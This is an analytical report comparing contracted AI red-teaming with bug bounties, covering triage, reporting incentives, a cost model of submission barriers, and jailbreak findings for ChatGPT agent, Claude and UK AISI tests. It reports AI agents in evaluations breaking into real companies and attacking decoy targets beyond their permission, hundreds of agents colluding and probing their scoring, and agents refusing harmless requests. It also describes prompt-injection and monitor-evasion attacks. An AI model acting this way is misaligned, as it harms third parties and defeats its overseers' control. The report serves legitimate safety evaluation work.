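Four experienced organisations testing Astra found nothing that met the criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The company then put mitigations in place. Its staff could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI says it gave the outside testers feedback on blocking decisions, but doesn't mention showing them the monitor's reasoning, which the GPT-5.6 testers could read. The outside testers may therefore have had less information.

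The internal searches also used a lot of computing, with one part taking an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the model under attack alone. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. Another possible explanation is that the outside testers found jailbreaks that fell short of the severity criteria. OpenAI could narrow the explanations by publishing the outside testers' hours and the number of findings at each grade.

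### The testing firm's incentives

The developer pays the testing firm and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose clients rehire a tactful firm 90% of the time and a blunt one 70% of the time. After each job, the tactful firm can expect nine more contracts from the same client (0.9 ÷ 0.1), while the blunt one can expect about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3). A 20-point difference in the rehire rate would leave the blunt firm with about a quarter as much future work from that client.

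A contracted firm has good reason to find something, because finding nothing would make it look like a waste of money. But it is under pressure to produce findings the client will welcome, such as a dozen flaws that engineers can repair before the launch, rather than any that would delay it. This pressure needn't lead the firm to hide what it finds.

The client can also influence the findings through its choice of scope, even if everyone is honest. For example, a bakery owner who loves that her AI assistant pays bills while she sleeps might ask the firm to test only how it handles suspicious emails. The firm could do this carefully and write an honest report, even if its staff privately think that no assistant should make payments unsupervised. The contract should therefore let the firm list the threats it would have tested if it had chosen the scope.

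Firms usually answer that they depend on their reputation. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it works best when outsiders can see their mistakes. If the report is confidential and a thief later empties the bakery's account, other clients may never learn which firm tested the assistant, or whether the bakery ignored the firm's advice.

Long relationships with testing firms are useful as well as risky. OpenAI argues that firms which have tested several of its models already know its policies and safeguards, so they don't start from scratch each time. This is plausible, and a new firm might need weeks to catch up. But a firm that has learned one developer's systems this well has also become more dependent on that developer. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit by replacing one of its four organisations for each launch.

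Using several firms helps because one may find what another misses. Giving them all the same narrow brief would remove most of this advantage, since they would all miss whatever it left out.

Fixed reporting rights deal with the problem more directly. A contract signed before testing starts can give the firm the right to publish its conclusions by a certain date, and let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker. Without a deadline, the developer could effectively block publication by postponing it indefinitely. The EU code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication has the same purpose. The contract should also set the fee in advance, regardless of what the report concludes.

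Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for months, with continuing access to its staff, internal tests and plans, so they can notice threats outside the scope of an ordinary contract. But they may also grow fond of their colleagues and start to feel the same deadline pressure. To protect their independence, it would help if someone other than the developer chose and paid them, and if they could report to a regulator or the board without asking permission.

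The GPT-5.6 results can't establish that independence matters. UK AISI, a government body, reported failures in every round, but it had somewhat different access, and OpenAI didn't publish the private organisations' findings in comparable detail. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing UK AISI's unflattering forecast about its own product.

### When a test reaches a real company

A developer may hire specialists partly because it expects them to run dangerous tests safely. It should check that they can, because several tests went wrong in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about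 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Some of the year's misconfigured tests involved Irregular, a security firm that specialises in evaluating AI models' hacking abilities. A developer would look for that kind of expertise in a partner, so choosing a well-qualified firm evidently isn't enough to keep a test contained.

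If a red-team test has a connection to the outside world that the people running it didn't intend, a model instructed to break into something may attack a real company's systems along with the practice targets. Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards to see what it can do. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

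OpenAI has since measured how readily its models attack the test environment. It took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted decoy targets in the surrounding equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. People who build test environments should therefore assume that the model will try to get out.

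After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its own tests more strictly and added monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. Irregular reported that it tested Astra in sealed environments without access to the public internet. A developer that hires an outside firm should ask for evidence of these safeguards. For example, someone who didn't build the environment could test its isolation by trying to send a harmless message out before the model goes in, and again after every configuration change.

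The contract should also settle who watches the outgoing traffic and who can stop the test. If the assistant reaches a real mill's computers, someone has to phone the miller that day, so the bakery and the testing firm should agree beforehand on who will call.

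## Checking the reports that arrive

A bounty brings in reports of very uneven quality, and someone has to triage them by sorting, reproducing and grading them. Developers have to triage far more reports than they end up paying for. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions (about 19%) to its own software bounty since December 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

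### From intake to appeal

Suppose the bakery offers a bounty for flaws in its purchasing assistant, and a tester reports that hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant pay a stranger.

At intake, a reviewer checks that the report is in scope and complete. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. The reviewer can return a report that lacks these before anyone spends time investigating it.

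The reviewer then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, because the bakery pays only for the first. Doing this before trying the attack makes sense, since comparing two reports may take minutes, while reproducing the attack may take hours.

To reproduce the flaw, the reviewer sends the invoice to a copy of the assistant. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the free data-transfer program curl, asks testers for a self-contained script that triggers each flaw they report. Otherwise, his team has to write one.

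The next thing to check is severity, which testers tend to overstate. In November 2026 curl's team assessed 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an automated scanner run by Anthropic. The scanner had found a real flaw in 41 cases but had usually overstated its severity. Only five were confirmed as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four claims, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

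The reward usually depends on the flaw's severity. In July, GitHub (2026) replaced its ranges with fixed sums, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, because ranges left testers uncertain and made work for its staff. OpenAI's quality multiplier instead adds another judgment to each reward. Fixed sums leave less to argue about but make the severity grade matter more. At GitHub, a high-severity flaw earns $3,000 more than a medium one.

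Testers who disagree with a decision on their report need a way to appeal. Immunefi, a bounty platform, lets them dispute a report that has been paid or closed only by requesting mediation. At curl, anyone can object to the grade of a minor flaw, and the team will reassess it if the argument is convincing. The bakery could ask someone who had no part in the first decision to hear appeals, preferably not the owner, whose money is at stake.

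### What is harder with AI systems

The same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, a reviewer needs about 3/p runs, where p is the attack's success rate. An attack that works 10% of the time needs 29 runs, and one that works 2% of the time needs 149. The bakery should ask testers how often their attack worked and in how many runs, so that its reviewer knows how many runs to try before giving up.

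The reviewer should also keep a copy of the version the tester attacked. If the attack works on that version but fails on the current one, the report was correct when the tester sent it, and an update has since blocked the attack, perhaps by accident. The rules should specify whether such a report earns a reward.

Even when an attack works every time, the tester and the company may disagree about whether it does harm. GitHub generally holds users responsible for prompt injection from content they chose to give an AI tool, because they decided to trust that content. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some prompt injections, so the same kind of attack could earn a reward there but not at GitHub.

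GitHub's position is reasonable for someone who downloads a stranger's code and runs it. It's less convincing for someone who asks an assistant to read a document, because most people don't expect an assistant reading an invoice to follow instructions in it, and the bakery can't reasonably tell its assistant to avoid invoices from outsiders.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose twelve testers each hide a payment order in an invoice, one in white text, one in a footnote, one in Frisian and so on. The bakery can make a repair and replay all twelve attacks. If it makes the assistant ask the owner before paying a new account, all twelve may stop working, and the bakery could reasonably treat them as one flaw. But if it only filters out white text, eleven attacks still work and look like separate flaws. The number of flaws therefore depends partly on the repair, and a developer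 that prefers narrow repairs may owe more rewards. It would be fairer for the bakery to tell testers in advance that it groups reports this way, since they may have to wait for the repair to learn what they have earned.

### What AI-written reports did to curl

Writing a convincing report used to require understanding the code and reproducing the flaw, which kept many bad reports out. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* explains that AI made such reports easy to write but not easy to check. The best-documented consequences are at curl, whose bounty program paid for reports of software flaws.

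The curl project's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In its earlier years, more than 15% of submissions proved to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he ended it because of a flood of worthless AI-generated reports, worse reports from humans, and testers who seemed more interested in finding fault than in helping. Debunking the reports took a long time and wore his team down.

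He had already tried milder measures. According to LWN, he asked testers to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat. He decided against an entry fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

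Stenberg suspected that the reward was a large part of the problem, but the reward alone can't explain why curl fared so much worse than other projects. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

Reports fell off at first after the reward ended, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By then, 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, and almost all showed signs of AI use. Removing the money may have improved quality, but better AI tools are probably the main explanation, because maintainers of many other projects, including Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

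The improvement gave the team more work. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports described vulnerabilities. At twice the volume and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, the team would receive about 31 vulnerabilities and 169 other reports in the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, and many of the others would describe ordinary bugs that also need fixing. The team can reject a worthless report and move on, but for a valid one it must write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, publish an advisory and correspond with the tester.

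Stenberg and his colleagues stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, and later said it was possibly their best decision in a long while. From 26 October they moved all flaws below high severity to a public tracker, where outsiders can help assess and repair them. Attackers can read the tracker too, so the team keeps serious flaws private. An AI developer could hardly publish jailbreaks that extract weapons information.

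In *Death by a thousand slops*, written before he ended curl's bounty, Stenberg (2025) expected the project to lose some highly skilled professionals if it dropped the reward. It's hard to tell how many left. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee used the company's scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, though there was no reward. Anthropic was presumably paying for the search, so the case doesn't show that independent testers will do such work unpaid.

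### Bugcrowd's queue and the new rules

In March 2026 Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional methods. Some of the added reports came from novices who used AI agents without checking the results, and some from automated systems that sent reports in bulk. Others seemed to come from security firms training their own AI, which sent thin reports from several accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their systems what a valid finding looks like.

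If "queue" here means reports waiting for review, the number arriving may have risen much less than the queue did. Suppose a platform has 500 reports waiting, and its reviewers can clear only the 100 that arrive each day. If arrivals rise by 80%, to 180 a day, for three weeks, the queue reaches 2,180, a rise of 336%.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes many of the rules that followed, including those at Immunefi and Cantina, another bounty platform. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) explains a stricter rule at Node.js, a widely used open-source project that had received over 30 reports in a month around the new year. The rule is based on Signal, HackerOne's score for a tester's past reports.

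| Organisation | New rule | Who is most likely to feel it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A working demonstration of real harm | Testers whose flaws are hard to demonstrate safely |
| Bugcrowd | An identity check after ten invalid reports, a possible 30-day suspension after ten in a row, and a permanent ban for mass submission | Testers with many rejections |
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid report | Newcomers |
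| Cantina | A deposit with each report, which the platform keeps if it finds spam or low-effort AI work | Testers with little money |
| Node.js | A Signal of at least 1.0, with newcomers who have no score sent to a chat channel instead | Newcomers |

Immunefi's cap seems the least harmful to careful testers, since it won't affect someone who files two reports a month. A rule like the one at Node.js would do more harm to an AI bounty. It could have turned away the Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's public contests.

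Demands for proof can also leave useful reports unrewarded. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and got nothing, because reviewers wanted proof that would have required using the keys in an attack. Bugcrowd's limits could also affect honest testers. If each of a tester's reports has a 15% chance of acceptance, there is about a 20% chance that none of the first ten is accepted (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). However, Bugcrowd reviews such accounts before suspending them, and not every unpaid report counts as invalid. The risk to honest testers is greater with AI flaws, because reviewers may fail to reproduce them.

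Bugcrowd advises against rejecting every report written with AI, because detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best testers use AI. Bugcrowd itself uses AI to prioritise reports and find duplicates. A developer that does the same should be careful with reports of prompt injection, because they contain text meant to hijack an AI that reads them. The sorting system shouldn't be able to approve payments.

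These figures come mainly from software bounties. The AI programmes had far fewer reports to check. Anthropic's 2024 bounty drew 113 in two months, and Google's first year of AI rewards brought over 140. Both came before the largest surge in reports, and Anthropic had chosen its testers, so neither shows how many reports an open AI bounty would receive today. Jailbreak reports may be easier to check, because a developer can replay a prompt and grade the answer automatically, rejecting a thousand bad prompts with little effort. However, Anthropic's experience shows that testers can learn to satisfy a grader without finding a real flaw.

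### A model of what barriers cost

Barriers reduce the number of reports, but they may also keep out people who would find serious flaws. Oyama and colleagues study this trade-off by extending Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's model from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*.

In the original model, the developer first chooses a release date and sets rewards for severe and minor bugs. Testers and attackers then decide how hard to search, each treating the others' effort as fixed. Doubling their effort quadruples its cost. Experts can look for either kind of bug, non-experts look only for minor ones, and attackers want only severe ones. Whoever finds a bug first gets all the benefit, because the developer pays only for the first report and patches any bug that an attacker exploits.

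Oyama and colleagues concentrate on the case where experts search only for severe bugs. Suppose there are n experts who each put in effort α, and m attackers who each put in effort μ, making s = n + m searchers in all. An expert's chance of finding a given bug first is

P = (s − 1)α / (s[(n − 1)α + mμ]).

If everyone searches equally hard, this comes to 1/s, an equal share. The expert's expected payoff is

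K × P × (r + p) − ½cα²,

where K is the chance that a severe bug remains at release, r is the value of the reputation gained, p is the reward and c sets the cost of effort. Attackers face a similar calculation, with their illicit gain in place of the reward and reputation. In this model, a higher reward for severe bugs makes testers more likely to win the race and attackers less likely. Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a bounty with well-chosen rewards is more profitable than no bounty.

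Oyama and colleagues add a cost of taking part, such as a deposit or the time needed to prove a flaw. Experts join until the expected payoff only just covers that cost. Attackers don't submit reports, so they don't pay it. The developer, meanwhile, pays a triage burden β for each unit of the experts' total effort, nα. Its cost, apart from minor bugs, is

K × (m × Pₐ × D + n × P × p) + β × n × α,

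where Pₐ is each attacker's chance of finding the bug first and D is the cost of a breach. The three parts are breach damage, rewards and triage.

In the base case, raising the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750 cuts the pool from 25.8 experts to 8.8. (The units are arbitrary.) With fewer rivals, each remaining expert searches about 17% harder, but total effort still falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers win more races, so expected damage rises from about 8.6 to 12.2. The developer pays less in rewards, about 2.1 instead of 4.5, but is still 1.18 worse off before counting triage.

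The triage saving is β times the fall in effort, or 5.58β. The barrier therefore breaks even when β is 1.18/5.58, or about 0.211, and gives a net benefit only above that. This threshold rises with the cost of a breach. It is 0.118 if a breach costs 10 units, 0.211 in the base case of 30 units, and 0.849 if a breach costs 100.

A platform might not notice that the developer is less well protected, because each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, which makes success rates per tester look better.

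### A test that uses the developer's own records

A developer can't easily measure β, so Oyama and colleagues suggest a more practical test. A barrier has helped if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in the number of valid reports of severe bugs. The test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find every bug the missing reports would have covered.

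Here is an example with invented figures for the year before and the year after a new barrier.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost of checking them, at $150 each | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Rewards | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Valid severe reports | 20 | 17 |

The developer saves $140,000 but loses three severe reports. If a breach costs $40,000, the expected damage is at most $120,000, which is less than the savings, so the barrier passes the test. If a breach costs $500,000, the expected damage could be up to $1.5 million, so the barrier fails the test.

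Failing doesn't prove that the barrier did harm, because attackers may not find all three bugs. The developer breaks even if attackers find about 9% of the bugs ($140,000/$1.5 million), so it can ask whether the true share is likely to be higher. The fall from 20 reports to 17 could also easily be chance, and a busy developer may need to combine several years or programmes to get a reliable number.

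### How far to trust the model

The model's greatest weakness is that it doesn't include spam. In the model, reports increase with experts' search effort, and each costs the same to check. Platforms introduced barriers to stop people who send worthless reports with hardly any effort, but the model leaves out this benefit of barriers. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would require a model with a separate flow of spam. A filter that removed only worthless reports would reduce triage costs without losing any experts, though such filters are hard to build.

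The threshold also applies only if the developer leaves its reward unchanged. If the developer readjusts the reward after introducing the barrier, it gains nothing from the barrier in the base case at any triage burden, because it could have reduced the pool of testers more cheaply by paying less. But this is true only if smaller rewards bring fewer reports. At curl, the reward fell to zero and the volume of reports later doubled, so developers probably have less control over volume than they do in this version of the model.

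The base-case numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that attackers find most bugs first. When Oyama and colleagues instead assumed that attackers found between 5% and 50% of the bugs first, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, which strengthens the case for barriers. Testers and attackers may also look for different bugs. RAND, a research organisation, found that less than 1% of its sample of secret software flaws came to light independently within 90 days, and about 40% within fourteen years. If testers and attackers find few of the same bugs, losing a tester helps attackers less than the model implies.

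The model fits AI flaws even less well. It treats a severe bug as closed once anyone finds it, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many variants open. Losing one report might then do little damage compared with losing the only tester who understands the underlying weakness. The model is therefore most useful to an AI developer as a reminder to count the severe reports that stop arriving, as well as the bad ones.

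### Checking a contracted report

A testing firm does much of the sorting before it delivers its report. The bakery might receive twelve findings and a log of 300 failed attempts from one firm, instead of 200 overlapping reports from 80 strangers. The bakery can also phone the firm when a finding is unclear.

The developer still has to check the findings. In June 2026, a Trail of Bits engineer finished a week of examining curl's code, apparently with the help of OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported that this produced 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability about a week later. More may have been confirmed since. This was a code review, not an AI red-team exercise, but 22 issues from one careful person still gave the team a fair amount of work.

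Synack's *The Bug Bounty Model Is Failing* claims that Synack confirms every finding before customers see it and shows them how many hours its vetted testers spent on each part of a system. Synack sells this service as a replacement for open bounties, so it has a strong incentive to make the difference look large, but the record of hours is a real advantage.

Severity grades need a different check. Bounty testers earn more by exaggerating severity, so the developer's reviewers know to look for exaggeration, whereas a firm that grades its own findings has reason to be lenient with its client. The bakery could remove the firm's grades from a few findings, give them to someone outside both the firm and the bakery's product team, and see whether that person grades them as more severe.

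It should also replay some of the failures. If a tenth of the 300 failed attempts had succeeded without the testers noticing, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those successes. The reviewer would need to check the bank records as well as the assistant's replies, because the assistant might say it won't pay an invoice and then pay it.

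## What each approach has found

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a good system for comparing the two approaches. Outside experts tested it before and after its release on 17 July 2025, and OpenAI opened a bounty on it on the day of release. Anthropic's Claude models have also gone through both kinds of testing, though Anthropic sometimes reports the two sets of results together.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and read accounts that a user connects, such as Google Drive. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards it would use for a model that could. Human testers concentrated on biological misuse and prompt injection.

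OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the most detail on biology. Sixteen experienced testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, attacked a pre-release version. They made 179 submissions and thought 110 of them showed unsafe behaviour. The other 69 seemed safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent had apparently refused harmless requests. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either patched each of these or decided that its policy allowed the content, but doesn't say how many it patched.

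FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours on the agent over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system. A bounty that pays only for complete jailbreaks would have paid nothing for this warning, although an engineer may find it more useful than another jailbreak.

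UK AISI had far more inside information. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI could read OpenAI's policies and the monitoring models' reasoning, and use versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned UK AISI's accounts. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks. It started on an older model, o3, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. By the end, finding a new attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finishing, though someone with several accounts might last longer.

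CAISI, the US government's counterpart, found two conventional security flaws that seemed useless at first because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with a hijack of the agent, which could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Eight months later, OpenAI's safety bounty set 50% as the minimum success rate for a hijack, so an independent tester with a similar attack could have narrowly missed the minimum. The security bounty would probably have paid for the underlying flaws, but a tester who thought they were useless might have stopped before finding the combination.

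| Testers | Effort | Access | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 testers with biosafety-related doctorates | Hours not given | Pre-release product with early safeguards | 16 of 179 submissions above the risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours | Not described | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Four rounds | Prototypes, policies and monitors' reasoning | Seven universal attacks |
| CAISI | Hours not given | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws, combined into one attack |
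| Several cybersecurity organisations | Hours not given | Not described | Withheld |
| Bounty testers | Hours not given | The released product | None |

OpenAI withheld the cybersecurity organisations' prompt injection findings to avoid giving attackers a guide, but it published scores from its own tests of the model without the surrounding defences. On one set of attacks that required the agent to fetch sensitive information, the model resisted 67%, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent. Readers can tell from these scores that the problem was serious, but not how many flaws the outside organisations found.

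The bounty is even harder to assess. OpenAI let accepted testers start on 29 July, twelve days after the release. If nobody succeeded, one reason may be that the experts had already found the easier attacks and OpenAI had blocked them. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because OpenAI fixed what the experts found, their findings don't show how hard it is to find the next vulnerability.

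### What the agent could do without its safeguards

OpenAI gave some of the experts a version of the model that answered everything, to learn how much help an attacker would get if the safeguards failed.

Eight members of SecureBio tested this version. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Two virologists from the group spent about ten hours questioning it by hand and found it better than earlier models at handling long requests with many parts. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each testing it and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help trained researchers considerably but still made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

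OpenAI also gave people without a biology background written tests on two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one test, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. The experts' view and the novices' scores are compatible, because a trained person can recognise and correct mistakes that a novice would follow.

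### Claude models

Expert testers influenced how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic reports that some outside red-teaming partners found the model's performance "qualitatively" different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic cited this, along with better scores on stand-ins for weapons tasks, when it decided to release the model under stricter protections. A jailbreak bounty couldn't have produced the partners' judgement, which required examining several models closely enough to compare them.

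Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tested those protections. Its own staff, outside partners and bounty testers found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, though usually of much lower quality than an unguarded model would give. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all of them. The redacted public report doesn't separate the bounty's jailbreaks from the others or give the hours spent on each, so readers can't tell which group was more productive.

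The report also shows that bounty findings can be used to test newer defenses. Anthropic collected attacks from earlier bounty testing that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer, and replayed them against newer classifiers. The older system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one 98.3%, which cut the share getting through by about three quarters. In another experiment, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 testers and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A large, varied pool is valuable for this kind of training even if nobody finds a universal jailbreak. However, the same people wrote both halves, so a newcomer's attacks might be harder to block.

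Anthropic has also given government experts inside information. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, and that the teams spoke daily during critical phases. A developer could in principle give bounty testers the same scores, but it would have to trust every one of them with information that helps people get past its classifiers.

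In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but that it didn't reach the company's threshold for creating novel ones. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that UK AISI found Claude Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 at hacking, but modestly worse.

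Internal and external red teams also attacked the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, the public model released alongside Mythos 5. But it was Amazon researchers who reported the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. They were not under contract to test the model and apparently were not seeking a reward. The red teams may have missed the jailbreak, or they may have found something similar and thought it minor.

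Anthropic has also tested one Claude model for prompt injection through both external red teaming and a live bounty. The results are easier to compare because the model and the risk were the same, but a fair comparison also requires that both groups attacked the same products with the same defences switched on.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't give the number of those systems. It mentions research on more than 30 systems, but that includes tests of scientific knowledge, hacking and other abilities. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

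Testers broke every system, so the useful measure is how long each one took to break. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, by testing whether they could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

That is about a 42-fold increase, but its size is very uncertain if each figure comes from a single search. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, search times vary so much that the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The fact that the second search needed a new method is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio.

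Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives an example in which jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Systems whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability explaining about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

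UK AISI later spent six hours jailbreaking GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Developers have generally defended biology more heavily than cybersecurity, so this time doesn't suggest that safeguards got worse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps.

Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated attack that takes an expert twenty minutes to set up may need a great deal of computing to finish, so testers should report both the expert's time and the computing used.

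UK AISI's record shows what skilled people can do when they have time and, often, inside information. It is much weaker evidence of what an open pool of testers would do. It also doesn't show that a typical criminal could break these systems, since UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

### Findings by type

Scope rules strongly affect what bounties find. Piao and colleagues classify 17% of AI companies as actively explaining which AI reports they want, 44% as not mentioning AI reports, and 39% as rejecting them or having no reporting channel. But some differences between bounties and expert testing would remain even if every company accepted every report.

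| Kind of finding | Bounties and contests | Expert testing | Do scope rules explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and data leaks | A flaw exposing private chats earned $5,000 from OpenAI | CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT agent | Both find them |
| Account and platform abuse | In scope at OpenAI, but with no published example from its safety bounty | UK AISI's reports led to fixes in policy enforcement | No, secrecy is a likelier reason |
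| Universal jailbreaks | Anthropic's bounty and public challenge | UK AISI, on every system tested | Only for public bounties that exclude them |
| Deployment errors | A fault that let extra text through Anthropic's classifier | Routes around moderation in OpenAI's products | Both find them |
| Specialist help with dangerous work | No published example | SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent | Partly, but access and expertise matter more |
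| Multi-step misuse | Partly tested by Anthropic's sets of questions | UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked in multi-step tasks | Partly, but cost matters too |
| Gaps in monitoring | Anthropic checks its monitors on bounty traffic, but publishes no misses | UK AISI's universal attacks on OpenAI's monitors | No, testers usually can't see the monitor |

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the account abuse covered by OpenAI's safety bounty includes evading bans, getting around controls on automated use, and manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account. OpenAI is secretive about the reports it accepts, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that testers haven't found such abuse. Its separate security bounty may well have rewarded some flaws that involved accounts.

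Both approaches have produced universal jailbreaks, but these may not be equally dangerous. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. On the last question, the pass mark was 5, successful answers averaged 5.0, and a model without safeguards averaged 7.2. UK AISI's experts, by contrast, were looking for attacks that kept nearly all of a model's accuracy. Jailbreaks can differ greatly in this respect, since Anthropic found that some methods cut a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as little as 32%.

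Deployment errors are a good reason to run a bounty after release. Experts who test a prototype can't find a mistake that engineers make on launch day, while bounty testers can attack the product that customers use. But inside access also has advantages. UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI says testing the complete system was especially useful. Anthropic says in its 2025 report that it counts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities, which should encourage testers to report them.

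A developer couldn't get SecureBio's findings just by widening a bounty's scope. The testers needed a model without safeguards, years of laboratory experience, and earlier models for comparison. They also had no single flaw to submit. If the bakery wanted to know whether its chatbot could teach someone to run a rival bakery, it would need a baker to judge a long series of answers, and it might usefully learn that the chatbot can't do this yet.

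Bounties may be able to test for multi-step misuse, at least in part. Anthropic expects someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and its bounty approximates this by requiring one method to work on several questions. But testers don't have to carry out a plan and deal with what goes wrong. If they had to do so with an agent, the developer would have to grade the whole record, and a tester might have to repeat hours of work each time a safeguard interrupted it. Few people will do that for a small chance of a reward.

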